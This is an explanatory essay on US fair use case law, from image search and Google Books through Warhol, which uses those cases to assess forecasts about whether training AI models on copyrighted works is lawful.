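A search engine can show pictures without keeping copies of them. Arriba Soft ran an early search engine for pictures. Its crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, downloaded pictures at full size. Arriba's software shrank each one to a thumbnail, a small version with less detail, and then deleted the full-size copy. Searches returned a page of thumbnails. Clicking on one displayed the full-size picture inside Arriba's page, but the user's browser fetched it from the original website, a technique called in-line linking or embedding.

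Google Books later worked differently, since Google kept complete scans of the books but showed only a few lines at a time.

### Kelly v. Arriba Soft

Leslie Kelly photographed the American West and used the pictures to attract visitors to his websites, where he sold books and travel packages. In January 1999 Arriba's crawler copied 35 of his photographs. When he objected, Arriba deleted the thumbnails that came from Kelly's own sites and stopped crawling those sites. Kelly sued anyway, and Judge Gary Taylor in California ruled for Arriba. On appeal, Judge T.G. Nelson, writing for a Ninth Circuit panel in *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corporation* (2003), considered each of the four fair use factors in turn.

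Kelly argued that the purpose of Arriba's use weighed against fair use because Arriba had added nothing to his pictures. Nelson replied that Arriba was using them for a different purpose. Kelly's photographs were meant to be looked at, while the thumbnails helped people find things on the web and blurred if anyone enlarged them. Nelson contrasted this with converting a music CD to MP3 files, which people still play for entertainment. Arriba was a business, but it was not selling Kelly's pictures or advertising with them, so its commercial motive counted only slightly against it.

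The second factor, the nature of the work, favoured Kelly because his photographs were creative, but only slightly because they were already on the internet. The amount copied favoured neither side, because Arriba had taken whole pictures but people could hardly recognise a picture from a piece of it. Nelson found no harm to the market for Kelly's photographs. Anyone who wanted a good copy would still have to go to Kelly's site, and the thumbnails were likely to lead people there.

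In July 2003 a reader could have drawn from this a reasonably clear prediction that a search engine would be allowed to copy whole works if what it showed people was too poor in quality to replace the originals. Its weak point was the assumption that nobody was selling thumbnail-sized pictures.

The opinion did not rule on the full-size pictures. In February 2002 the same judges had held that Arriba infringed Kelly's rights by displaying them through in-line links. A leading copyright treatise objected that, by this logic, browser makers would be liable too. In July 2003 the judges withdrew that part of their 2002 decision because neither side had asked the trial judge to rule on it. This left lawyers who advised websites about in-line links without an appellate precedent to rely on.

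### Perfect 10 v. Google

Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models in a magazine and on a subscription website. Other websites had posted its pictures without permission, and Google's image search was turning them into thumbnails. Perfect 10 sued Google in November 2004 and a few months later licensed a British company to sell small versions of the pictures for mobile phones. The British company sold about 6,000 a month.

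Perfect 10 asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still going on. To rule on such a request, a judge has to estimate who will probably win, so the ruling is itself a forecast. Judge Howard Matz ruled on the request in *Perfect 10 v. Google, Inc* (2006). *Kelly* was binding precedent, the technology was almost the same, and he quoted Nelson's opinion at length. He also required Perfect 10 to show that it could overcome Google's fair use defence, which should have helped Google. But he concluded that the thumbnails were probably not fair use.

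Matz relied on two differences from *Kelly*. First, Google's AdSense programme placed advertisements on other people's websites and shared the revenue. Some sites with stolen Perfect 10 pictures appeared to carry these advertisements, so Google could earn money by sending people there. Second, Google's thumbnails were about the same size and quality as the pictures on sale for phones, and Matz thought people would be less likely to pay for a picture they could save for free. He found that three factors slightly favoured Perfect 10 and that the amount copied favoured neither side. He was "reluctant to issue a ruling that might impede the advance of internet technology", but believed that the precedents required him to do so.

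The Ninth Circuit reversed Matz on the thumbnails in May 2007. In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007), Judge Sandra Ikuta accepted both differences but thought they were too small to matter. Matz had not found that anyone had downloaded a thumbnail to a phone, so the harm "remains hypothetical". AdSense brought in $630 million in the quarter he had looked at, but nobody knew how much of that came from sites with infringing pictures. Ikuta gave much more weight to the public benefit of search. She suggested that a search engine can be more transformative than a parody, since a parody usually entertains people just as the original did.

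The appeals court's May opinion put the burden of proof on Perfect 10, but an amended version put it on Google, according to Quimbee's *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc. and Google, Inc*, a summary for law students. Google won under both versions, so the burden of proof does not explain why Matz and the appeals court disagreed.

Matz's decision shows the risk of forecasting from precedent. He had read the right case, had the evidence in front of him, and knew which court would review his decision. Yet someone with no legal training who assumed that Google would win because Arriba had won would have made a better forecast. Matz had noticed a real gap in *Kelly*, which had not considered a market for small pictures, but he could not tell from *Kelly* how much proof of harm the appeals court would want before treating harm to that market as decisive.

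### The server test

Matz's ruling on the full-size pictures fared better. Perfect 10 argued that Google displayed them, since they appeared inside a page with a Google address. To explain the choice he faced, Matz imagined a football fan's website that shows a photograph of Pelé, which the visitor's browser fetches from a second website. Under an "incorporation test", the fan's site displays the photograph, because people see it there. Under a "server test", only the second site displays it, because that site stores the file and sends it out.

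He admitted that both tests could give silly results. The server test would spare a website called "Infringing Content For All!" from direct liability if it only embedded stolen pictures from other sites. The incorporation test would make any site that embedded such a picture directly liable, even one set up to help the police find pirates. He chose the server test partly because website owners could understand it and partly because copyright owners could still sue the embedding site for secondary liability.

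Ikuta agreed, but she relied on the wording of the statute. Under the Copyright Act, to display a work is to show a "copy" of it, and a copy is a material object in which the work is stored. Google stored no copies of the full-size pictures. It gave the browser an address, and another company's computer sent the picture.

A contemporary FindLaw column, *Google wins the right to display thumbnails*, pointed out that a website can embed a picture without visitors knowing it comes from somewhere else. It suggested that courts might confine the test to situations like Google's.

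Some New York judges later rejected the server test. In 2018 Judge Katherine Forrest ruled against several news organisations that had embedded tweets containing Justin Goldman's photograph of the American football player Tom Brady. She held that the location of the file does not determine who displays it. She added that Google's users had clicked on a thumbnail, whereas readers of the news stories saw the photograph as soon as the page opened. In 2021 Judge Jed Rakoff also rejected the test in a case about a broadcaster that had embedded a photographer's video of a starving polar bear. The Ninth Circuit reaffirmed the test in 2023, in a suit by photographers against Instagram.

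A forecast based on *Perfect 10* was therefore right in California but unreliable in New York, which is outside the Ninth Circuit. A website that embeds a picture can often get the claim dismissed in California without the court considering fair use. In New York, the website may have to prove that the embedding was fair use.

### Google scans the libraries

In 2004 Google began scanning books from major research libraries, including Harvard, Stanford, Oxford and the University of Michigan. It kept an image of every page, extracted the text and indexed it. Each library could download copies of the books it had supplied. By 2015 Google had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). Anyone could search for a word and see which books contained it, how often it appeared, and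 up to three "snippets" of the text around it.

The Authors Guild and several writers sued Google on September 20, 2005, and five publishers followed a month later. They objected mainly to Google having copied millions of entire books to provide the service, and much less to people learning which books mentioned a word. Matthew Sag (2011), in *The Google Book Settlement and the Fair Use Counterfactual*, thought that a loss for Google could have threatened internet search in general, since every search engine has to copy material before people can search it.

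The parties announced a settlement on October 28, 2008, before any court had ruled on fair use. Google would pay $125 million. In return, it could go beyond search and sell digital copies of whole books to consumers and subscriptions to universities and other institutions. Google would deduct 10% of the revenue for its costs, and copyright owners would get 70% of the rest, or about 63% of the total. A new registry would find the owners and pay them.

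The main difficulty was that the settlement covered every eligible copyright owner who did not opt out. It would have let Google sell "orphan works", books whose copyright owners nobody could find, without permission. Competitors would have had no such right. The court received hundreds of objections, including some from France and Germany, and the US Justice Department advised against approval. In November 2009 the parties limited the deal to books published in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, which by one estimate halved its coverage. They also added an independent representative for owners who had not come forward.

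Judge Denny Chin rejected the revised settlement on March 22, 2011, finding it unfair to the authors the Guild claimed to represent. A class settlement needs a judge's approval, which many people had overlooked when they treated the 2008 announcement as the end of the dispute.

### What the settlement offer reveals

The settlement is at best a rough guide to what the two sides expected from a trial. Sag reports that owners would have received at least $60 for each book Google had already scanned. In *What is at stake in Authors Guild v. Google*, Sag estimated that Google would owe at least $750 for each of several million books if it lost. Since $60 is 8% of $750, the settlement might suggest that both sides gave the authors roughly an 8% chance of winning.

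That calculation doesn't work, because Google was paying for much more than an end to the lawsuit. If it had won on fair use, it could have continued offering search and snippets, but it still would have had no right to sell copyrighted books. Sag concluded that Google was in one respect better off compromising than winning, because a fair use ruling would also have helped its competitors, while the settlement gave only Google the right to sell orphan works. Authors would also have received more than $60 if their books sold, because they would have received most of the revenue.

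The total cash payment is no better as a guide. Sag counts at least $109.5 million in the revised deal, of which at least $45 million would have gone to owners of scanned books, $34.5 million to setting up the registry, and $30 million to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The $750 figure is also too high for any book whose owner had not registered the copyright in time.

The authors' conduct is slightly more informative. They never asked for a preliminary injunction or insisted that Google stop scanning during the long negotiations, as Project DISCO, a technology-industry blog, pointed out after the 2013 ruling. Authors who mainly wanted to be paid had little reason to stop the scanning, whatever they thought of their chances, though authors confident of winning might have tried to stop it before it reached millions of books. The offer is at most weak evidence that the authors doubted their case,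 and almost no evidence of how Google rated its own.

The authors would have done much better with the settlement than they did without it. The publishers settled separately with Google in 2012 on undisclosed financial terms, and the writers who kept litigating got nothing.

### Matthew Sag's forecast

The settlement also prompted a real forecast, because its critics needed a baseline to compare it with. Sag used what he thought a court would have decided. He had a draft by July 2009, more than four years before any judge ruled on whether Google's scanning was fair use, and Laboratorium's *GBS Blogging* (2009) quoted it at the time.

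Sag predicted that scanning books for search would be fair use so long as copyright owners could opt out easily and at almost no cost. He relied on *Kelly*, *Perfect 10*, and *A.V. v. iParadigms*, which the Fourth Circuit had decided only a few months earlier. In *iParadigms*, four high-school students had sued the company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking service. Their schools required them to submit their work through Turnitin, and iParadigms kept complete copies to compare with later essays. The court held that this was fair use because the company copied the essays to detect cheating and had no interest in what the students had to say.

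Sag calls this kind of copying non-expressive use, which means copying a work to index or analyse it without showing its expression to readers. *iParadigms* is a purer example than *Kelly*, where users saw a small version of the whole photograph.

Sag argued for the opt-out on the basis of cost. He estimated that the libraries held about 8.4 million different books that might still be in copyright. If it cost $200 to find the owner of each one and agree a licence, Google would have to spend $1.68 billion before it paid any royalties. Search engines had already solved a similar problem on the web, where they index a site unless its owner adds a few lines of code to exclude them. He thought a court would accept the same arrangement for books if most owners did not mind being included and the rest could opt out easily.

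Sag correctly predicted that Google would win and that judges in New York would follow the search engine cases from California. He was too cautious in expecting the ruling to depend on an opt-out. He told readers who disagreed with him that a ruling with an opt-out was at least the best that Google could reasonably hope for, and Google got a better one. The Second Circuit mentioned that Google removed books from snippet view on request, but it did not rely on this when it weighed the four fair use factors. Because Google was offering an opt-out, no court had to decide what would happen if it stopped.

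Sag attached no probability to his forecast, so it cannot receive a Brier score. But it was much more specific than most legal predictions, and specific enough that part of it could turn out wrong.

### HathiTrust and the Google Books rulings

In September 2011, six months after Judge Chin rejected the settlement, the Authors Guild brought a second case, against HathiTrust, an organisation in which libraries had pooled the digital copies Google made for them. Users who searched for a word saw the page numbers on which it appeared but none of the text. The libraries also gave full digital copies to readers who were blind or otherwise unable to use printed books.

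Judge Harold Baer ruled for the libraries in 2012, and the Second Circuit agreed in June 2014 that both uses were fair. It called a searchable database of full texts "a quintessentially transformative use". After that, the main differences Google's critics could still point to were that Google was a for-profit company and that it showed people some of the text.

Judge Chin ruled for Google in November 2013, and the Second Circuit upheld his decision on October 16, 2015. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, had proposed in a 1990 article that fair use should depend largely on whether a use is "transformative". The Supreme Court adopted the idea four years later in *Campbell*, the rap parody case. Leval had "no difficulty" concluding that Google's search function was highly transformative. Google's profit motive did not change his conclusion, since newspapers, book reviewers and parodists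 also work for money.

Leval spent longer on the snippets. He explained that searchers need them because a book that mentions "Einstein" 39 times may be about physics, or its author may have a cat called Einstein. But the more text people could see, the more likely they were to read it instead of buying the book, so he went through the limits Google had built in.

- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or about three lines.
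- A search showed no more than three snippets from a book, with no more than one from any page, and repeating the search brought up the same ones.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten, which together made up about 22% of each book.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all that anyone wanted.

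The authors' lawyers had tested these limits by paying researchers to spend weeks searching for different words in the plaintiffs' books. The researchers saw less than 16% of each book, in scattered pieces. Leval wrote that a coherent block of 16% "would raise a very different question".

Leval accepted that authors would lose some sales because of Google. A student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, for example, can find the year in a snippet and never buy the biography. But the biographer does not own that fact. Leval also thought that snippets would rarely satisfy someone who wanted the author's writing, and that a few lost sales were not enough to defeat fair use.

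The authors also argued that hackers might steal the scans and put whole books online. Leval took this seriously and said that a company which carelessly exposed authors to that risk might lose its fair use defence. Google won the point on the evidence, because it kept the scans on computers with no public internet access, the authors' own expert praised its security, and nobody could point to a theft.

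The authors also cited the failed settlement as proof that Google had been willing to pay for a licence. Leval replied that the settlement would have let people read large parts of the books, so it was not evidence of a market for search and snippets. He repeatedly limited his conclusion to the service as Google then ran it. He wrote that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had put the digitised books online.

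The Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2016), Google argued that the ruling followed the Court's instructions and did not conflict with any other appeals court's decisions. On April 18, 2016, the justices declined the case without giving reasons. This left the ruling in force in the Second Circuit and decided nothing for the rest of the country, though people sometimes describe it as the Supreme Court approving Google Books.

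### TVEyes, Zillow and the Internet Archive

In 2015, *Google Books* supported two predictions. The broad one was that copying whole works to make them searchable is fair use. The narrow one rested on a sentence about the third factor in the Second Circuit's opinion, where Judge Leval wrote that the amount a company copies matters less than the amount it makes "accessible to a public for which it may serve as a competing substitute". Three appeals over the next nine years tested which prediction was right.

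TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the broadcasts searchable by their words. Its customers, mostly businesses and other organisations that wanted to know what people were saying about them, paid about $500 a month. They could watch, save and share an unlimited number of clips, each up to ten minutes long. Fox News sued in 2013, and Judge Alvin Hellerstein held in 2014 that searching and watching were both fair use.

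The Second Circuit reversed him in February 2018. On appeal, Fox challenged only the watching, downloading and sharing of clips, not the search function. The judges thought helping people find a clip was somewhat transformative. But TVEyes was giving its customers nearly all the Fox content they wanted to see, and Fox could have charged for it. The court recalled Leval's remark that *Google Books* tested the boundaries of fair use, and held that TVEyes had gone past them.

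VHT, a company that photographs houses for estate agents, brought the next case, against the property website Zillow. Zillow had a home-improvement section called Digs, where people could look for kitchen and bathroom ideas. Its staff chose and labelled 3,921 of VHT's photographs so that visitors could search them, and Digs showed them at full size. In March 2019 the Ninth Circuit, which had also decided *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*, ruled that this was not fair use. Zillow had built a closed collection instead of crawling the web and directing people to the source of each picture, and people looked at the photographs for much the same reason as before, to see an attractive room.

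The Internet Archive relied on library lending rather than search. It scanned printed books and lent the scans to one reader at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library owned. It dropped that limit for about twelve weeks in 2020, when the pandemic had closed libraries. Four publishers sued over 127 books and won, before Judge John Koeltl in 2023 and in the Second Circuit in September 2024. By then the appeals court also had to apply the Supreme Court's narrower reading of "transformative" in *Warhol* (2023), and it held that giving people the same book to read on a screen was not transformative. It accepted that the Archive was not acting commercially, but found that free scans could replace the e-book lending licences that publishers already sold to libraries.

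The broad prediction failed in *VHT* and was at best half right in *TVEyes*, where Fox did not challenge the search function. The narrow prediction was right in all three cases, and Leval had written it in 2015, so it was not adjusted afterwards to fit them.

### What separated the winners from the losers

| Case | What the company or library copied | What users could see | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
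| *Kelly* (2003) | Whole photographs | Thumbnails | Fair use |
| *Perfect 10* (2007) | Whole photographs | Thumbnails | Probably fair use |
| *iParadigms* (2009) | Whole student essays | Mainly reports of matching passages | Fair use |
| *HathiTrust* (2014) | Whole books | Page numbers, or full text for print-disabled readers | Fair use |
| Google Books (2015) | Whole books | Up to three snippets per search | Fair use |
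| *TVEyes* (2018) | Whole broadcasts | Clips of up to ten minutes | Not fair use |
| *VHT v. Zillow* (2019) | Whole photographs | Full-size photographs | Not fair use |
| *Hachette* (2024) | Whole books | Whole books | Not fair use |

All eight defendants copied entire works, so the amount they copied cannot explain the results. Profit doesn't explain them either, since Google and iParadigms were businesses and won, while the Internet Archive is a charity and lost. It also mattered little in *Perfect 10* that Google had made thumbnails from pirated pictures, although its crawler could not distinguish those from authorized ones.

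The defendants that won mostly showed users a pointer to the work, or a version too small or fragmentary to replace it, while those that lost showed enough of the work to satisfy people who wanted it. The one clear exception is HathiTrust's service for print-disabled readers, which gave them the full text. The court allowed this partly because publishers barely served those readers.

This exception suggests a second possible explanation. Fox could sell clips, VHT could license photographs and the publishers were licensing e-books, but nobody had an established business selling snippets or lists of page numbers. Companies tend to sell whatever people want to see, so the two explanations usually predict the same outcome, and eight cases are too few to tell them apart. *Perfect 10* came closest to doing so, because Google showed only thumbnails but Perfect 10 had just started selling pictures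 of that size. The trial judge and the appeals court disagreed in that case.

Appeals courts reversed the trial judge on the main fair use question in two of the eight cases, *Perfect 10* and *TVEyes*. Both judges had a recent appellate ruling on similar technology. In *Perfect 10*, Matz gave *Kelly* too little weight, and in *TVEyes*, Hellerstein gave *HathiTrust* too much, so a forecaster could not have corrected both errors by always giving the latest precedent more weight or always giving it less.

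In each of these cases, the harm the court considered came from people seeing all or part of the plaintiff's own work without paying. None of the defendants was using its copies to produce new books, photographs or programmes, so the judges did not have to decide whether a company may copy a million novels to generate novels of its own.

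## Predictions for machine learning, 2009–2024

A machine learning program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. A program that recognises faces needs thousands of photographs, and one that writes needs a great deal of text. Most of this material is under copyright, so legal scholars began asking whether the search engine rulings would also protect the copying that training requires. The scholars discussed here named the cases they relied on, and several said where they were unsure, but none gave a probability.

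### Reading by machines

The idea of non-expressive use predates the Google Books rulings. In *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*, Sag (2009) examined four services that copied whole works automatically: Google's stored copies of web pages, its image search, its book scanning and the plagiarism checker Turnitin. He argued that copyright protects authors against people who communicate their expression to the public, so copying that cannot substitute for their expression should count as highly transformative under the first fair use factor and harmless under the fourth.

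Sag proposed a principle for search engines and similar tools, years before chatbots were on sale. Applied to machine learning, it suggests that a company may train on whole works if the public never receives them.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, turned the principle into a flat rule in *Copyright for Literate Robots*, a July 2015 post on the blog The Laboratorium. He wrote that uses no human will ever see are "categorically non-infringing". He admitted that courts had not stated this rule in the cases, but thought it explained their decisions.

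In *Copyright for Literate Robots*, Grimmelmann (2015) traced the rule to a 1992 decision about video games. Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without paying Sega for a licence. It copied the code of three Sega games to work out how they communicated with the console, then wrote its own games, which contained only tiny excerpts of Sega's code. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had no other way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect.

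Grimmelmann also found two New York rulings that were hard to reconcile. Meltwater, which collected stories from 162,000 news websites and sent its customers alerts, lost in 2013. TVEyes, which did much the same for television and radio, won its first ruling in 2014. He thought the rulings differed because the judges pictured Meltwater as a tool for human readers and TVEyes as a machine. The Second Circuit reversed the TVEyes ruling in 2018, which removed most of the conflict.

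His most useful example for a forecaster is a 1908 Supreme Court ruling that the paper rolls in player pianos were not copies of the music, because nobody could read them. Congress changed the law the next year, since people could hear the music they played. Chatbots raise a similar difficulty, because nobody at the company reads the training copies, but customers read what the chatbot writes.

Grimmelmann assumed that the rule already gave AI researchers "free rein" over people's creative work, and this made him uneasy. The later ruling against Ross Intelligence counted against his assumption, because the company lost even though no customer ever saw its training copies.

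### Sobel's exception for expressive uses

Some scholars were confident that training would be lawful. Amanda Levendowski's *How Copyright Law Creates Biased Artificial Intelligence* concluded that teaching AI is fair use. She worried that developers who feared lawsuits would train on legally safe data even if it was biased.

Benjamin Sobel, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017) that the search engine cases would protect only part of machine learning. He attached the article to *Comments of Benjamin L. W. Sobel* (2019), his submission to the US Patent and Trademark Office. He expected courts to allow training for face recognition because the program needs the shape of the subject's face, which the photographer did not create, rather than the photographer's choices of lighting and angle.

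Sobel was much less sure about an experiment that Google researchers published in 2016. They wanted Google's suggested email replies to sound more conversational, so they trained a program on BookCorpus, a collection of thousands of novels that included unauthorised copies. A Google spokesman explained that romance novels were helpful because they express the same ideas in many different ways. Sobel pointed out that copyright protects exactly this variety of expression, so the company could hardly say it wanted only facts.

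The spokesman said the training was fair use because its purpose differed from the authors' and it did them no harm. Sobel thought a lawsuit over that experiment was unlikely. In 2018 OpenAI trained its first GPT model on the same collection of novels.

Sobel also argued that if anyone could train music-composing software on copyrighted recordings, machines would take over part of the market for background music, even if no new track copied an old one. The earlier cases had not considered this kind of market harm, but courts do ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant was doing. Sobel's example was Jukedeck, a start-up whose software composed music to order at low prices. Jukedeck had not disclosed all its training data, and Sobel did not accuse it of infringement.

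Whether that harm counts depends on a passage in the Google Books opinion that Sobel found ambiguous. Judge Leval wrote that authors may complain only of sales lost because people got the "protected aspect" of their work elsewhere. On that reading, a composer cannot object to competition from a new tune. Yet Leval also praised Google for hiding snippets of cookbooks and dictionaries, which people consult mostly for unprotected facts. Sobel noted that Leval had used the narrow reading as a trial judge in a 1980s case about J.D. Salinger's letters, and that the Second Circuit had reversed him. A forecaster therefore had reason to doubt that other judges would follow the narrow reading.

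Sobel's forecast is hard to grade because he wrote in one place in the 2019 comments that uses that threaten authors' markets are not fair, and in another that their legality is uncertain. Judge Alsup's 2025 ruling for Anthropic, which dismissed competition from new books as irrelevant, counts against the first claim, but almost any ruling could be consistent with the second.

### Lemley and Casey's warning

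In *Fair Learning*, Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey of Stanford (2020) argued that AI training should be fair use, at least when the developer wants only the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect. The developer of a self-driving car, for example, needs a photograph for the stop sign in it, not for the photographer's composition. No company could get permission from millions of photographers, so requiring it would in practice prevent the training without getting the photographers paid. Lemley and Casey are often cited for the view that training already is fair use, but their argument was about what the law should be.

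*Fair Learning* expresses less confidence about what courts would do and lists several reasons why judges might refuse the defence. The companies copy entire works for profit, judges dislike free riding, and the plaintiffs would often be individual artists facing very large corporations. Google Books was encouraging, but Meltwater and TVEyes had both lost. The paper explicitly presents rejection of the defence as a risk, not a prediction.

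They also thought the question became "much tougher" when a developer trains a system to write a song in the style of Ariana Grande, because the system uses the expression in her songs and might compete with them. Sobel had drawn roughly the same boundary, although he was less sympathetic to the companies.

One of their side predictions failed. They expected that many AI companies would be less willing than Google to risk their survival on fair use, because damages for millions of works could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. By November 2025, copyright owners had brought dozens of suits against companies that had taken that risk, including some start-ups.

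| Forecast | What the writer expected | Main cases | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sag (2009) | Copying that gives the public no expression is fair use | *Perfect 10*; the Turnitin and Google Books disputes | A company loses although its copies stayed internal |
| Grimmelmann (2015) | Copying for machines alone does not infringe | *Sega*, *Perfect 10*, Google Books | The same |
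| Sobel (2017) | Face recognition is safe; systems that produce competing works may not be | *Sega*, *Kelly*, Google Books | A court finds such a system fair and its competition irrelevant |
| Lemley and Casey (2020) | Training should usually be fair, but courts may disagree | *Sega*, Google Books, *TVEyes* | Very little, since they predicted only a risk |

### Google v. Oracle

When Lemley and Casey wrote, the Supreme Court was considering its first case on transformative use since *Campbell* in 1994, and they thought the whole doctrine might be at stake. Oracle had sued Google for copying about 11,500 lines of code from Oracle's Java software platform for use in Android phones. These lines name and organise the tasks that programmers can have the software perform. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks but kept Oracle's names so that programmers who knew Java could write Android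 apps without learning new commands.

A jury accepted Google's fair use defence in 2016, but an appeals court rejected it in 2018. On April 5, 2021, the Supreme Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, assumed without deciding that copyright covered the code. He called Google's use transformative because it let programmers build new products for smartphones. He added that a court weighing market harm should consider what the public gains from the copying. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, wrote in dissent that Google had badly damaged Oracle's business.

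AI companies had three reasons to welcome the ruling. The Court had kept the doctrine of transformative use, ruled for a large company even though it had copied for profit, and given weight to new products that the copying made possible. But Breyer relied heavily on the nature of the code. Unlike a novel, it was bound up with functions and ideas that copyright does not protect, and much of its value came from the time programmers had spent learning it.

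A forecaster should therefore have become much more optimistic about copying software interfaces, but only slightly more optimistic about training on books. Someone who had put the chance of fair use for training on novels at 60% might have raised it to 65%, but raising it to 90% would have meant ignoring half of the opinion.

### Warhol v. Goldsmith

In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that an artist could use her portrait of the musician Prince as a reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series of pictures from it. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company, Condé Nast, paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put an orange version on the cover of a tribute issue, and Goldsmith received nothing.

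On May 18, 2023, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Goldsmith, considering only the first fair use factor. Justice Sotomayor held that a new style or meaning, which Warhol's picture plainly had, was not enough to make a work transformative, though many people had assumed it was. Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's picture were both portraits of Prince that a magazine could use to illustrate a story about him. When two uses share a purpose and the later one is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, warned in dissent that the ruling would stifle new art.

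A forecaster should have lowered the odds most for systems whose output people buy instead of the originals, such as generators of stock pictures or background music. Face recognition was hardly affected. Sotomayor cited the Google Books opinion with approval, so there was no reason to think search engines were in danger.

For chatbots the effect was mixed, because the Court judged only one licence and said nothing against Warhol's other uses of the picture. OpenAI could argue that the purpose of copying a novel for training is to build a language model, whatever the model later writes. Authors could answer that the company builds the model in order to sell text. A forecaster might reasonably have gone back from 65% to 60% or a little lower. More importantly, forecasters now had reason to watch whether one work can replace another, because the ruling tied the first factor closely to that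 question. The ruling also made older statistics less reliable, including the 94% success rate for transformative uses, because courts decided those cases before the Supreme Court tightened the test.

### What the companies told courts

Copyright owners began suing the makers of image generators and chatbots shortly before *Warhol*. In April 2023 Stability AI told a California court that its image generator, Stable Diffusion, does not "store" any images. In August OpenAI told another California judge that the authors suing it had overlooked fair use. It added that the volume of text matters in training "more than any particular selection of text". In October Anthropic told the Copyright Office that copying was an intermediate step in extracting elements that nobody owns. In August 2024 Udio, which generates music, called its training "a quintessential 'fair use'".

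These statements are advocacy. A defendant's lawyer will not tell a judge that the case is close, so a motion's confidence is almost no evidence of its prospects. The same caution applies to Sy Damle, a lawyer for AI companies, who told Congress in 2023 that training "easily qualifies" as fair use if a system mostly produces text or pictures that do not infringe. Lemley later defended Stability AI, but his 2020 writing predates that case and is better evidence of what he expected than anything he filed for a client.

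In 2019, OpenAI answered the same Patent and Trademark Office request for comments as Sobel. It said that training was fair use under current law, but acknowledged that legal uncertainty was costly and said that someone with authority should resolve it.

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft also invoked *Betamax* early in the lawsuit that The New York Times filed in December 2023. The newspaper accused them of contributing to infringement by people who used ChatGPT to reproduce its articles, and the companies cited the staple-article rule in response. Microsoft's motion of March 2024 opened with Jack Valenti's Boston strangler remark.

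The Betamax defense, which protects sellers of products with substantial lawful uses from liability for their customers' infringement, was a weaker forecast for AI than the companies' argument that training is fair use. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and processes every request, which makes it more like Napster than Sony, which had no role in how people used its recorders after selling them. In 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let The New York Times proceed with its claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by users.

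### Can the search engine rulings cover a system that writes?

The companies argue from the rule that copyright does not cover facts, ideas or grammar. Google was allowed to copy whole books to extract facts about them, and OpenAI copied whole books to extract patterns of language. If the chatbot writes something that does not resemble any of the books, its readers receive no more of the authors' expression than Google's users did. The new text may compete with the books, just as a detective novel may lawfully compete with the hundred others its author has read. By February 2024, Authors Alliance's *Why Fair Use Supports Non-Expressive Uses* (2024) was using *iParadigms*, *HathiTrust* and Google Books to defend computer analysis of texts.

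*Sega* is the best precedent for the last step, because Accolade, unlike the search engines, used its copies to produce games that competed with Sega's.

Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, rejects the comparison in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025), which she published before any court had ruled on whether training generative AI is fair use. Her main objection is that the earlier defendants did not want the expression in what they copied. Accolade, for example, wanted to know how a game communicates with a console. A company that trains a chatbot on novels wants it to write well, and the novels are useful because they are well written.

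The objection is strong on the facts, as Google's explanation of why it chose romance novels shows, but it is less clear that wanting the expression makes the copying unlawful. A student may study a novelist's sentences to write better ones. Sobel replied that the student still has to pay for the books and gets no refund for being productive afterwards. But *Fair Learning* points out that a computer, unlike a person, cannot learn from a book without copying it, so a strict rule against copying would give authors a control over machine learning that they have never had over human learning. This argument is much more convincing for books that a company bought than for books it pirated.

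Charlesworth also denies that training extracts mere information. A list of every word of *Pride and Prejudice* in order is information about the novel, but anyone can use it to write out the novel. She borrows a distinction from Brauneis's *Copyright and the Training of Humans and Machines* (2024) between information about a work, such as its length, and information that a program derives from its contents.

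The *Pride and Prejudice* example fits a book that a model has memorised and can reproduce, but it fits other books poorly, because a model that adjusts its numbers slightly after processing a novel usually contains no list from which anyone could rebuild the text. How often models memorise books is a factual question, and the answer can vary by book.

Sag later saw complications. Besides asking whether generative AI is a non-expressive use, Sag (2024) discussed whether the developer had lawful access to the works and whether the output might substitute for authors' expression indirectly but systematically. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about both lawful access and substitution in 2025.

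Charlesworth concludes that all four factors weigh against the companies and that no precedent excuses what they did. Within months, two district judges ruled the other way on the overall question. She was right that no appeals court had approved copying creative works to generate new ones. But no court had approved scanning millions of library books when Google began doing it, and the studios had no copyright precedent for holding Sony liable. A lack of precedent is a reason to move a forecast towards 50%, regardless of which side raises it.

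## Court rulings on AI training, 2020–2026

The first American ruling on whether AI training is fair use came in a case about a search engine for lawyers. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in May 2020, two and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database where lawyers look up judicial opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes that Westlaw's editors add, which are short statements of the points of law in each opinion. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves explains that the editors try to keep a headnote under 800 characters. They generally follow the court's language, but the headnote must make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

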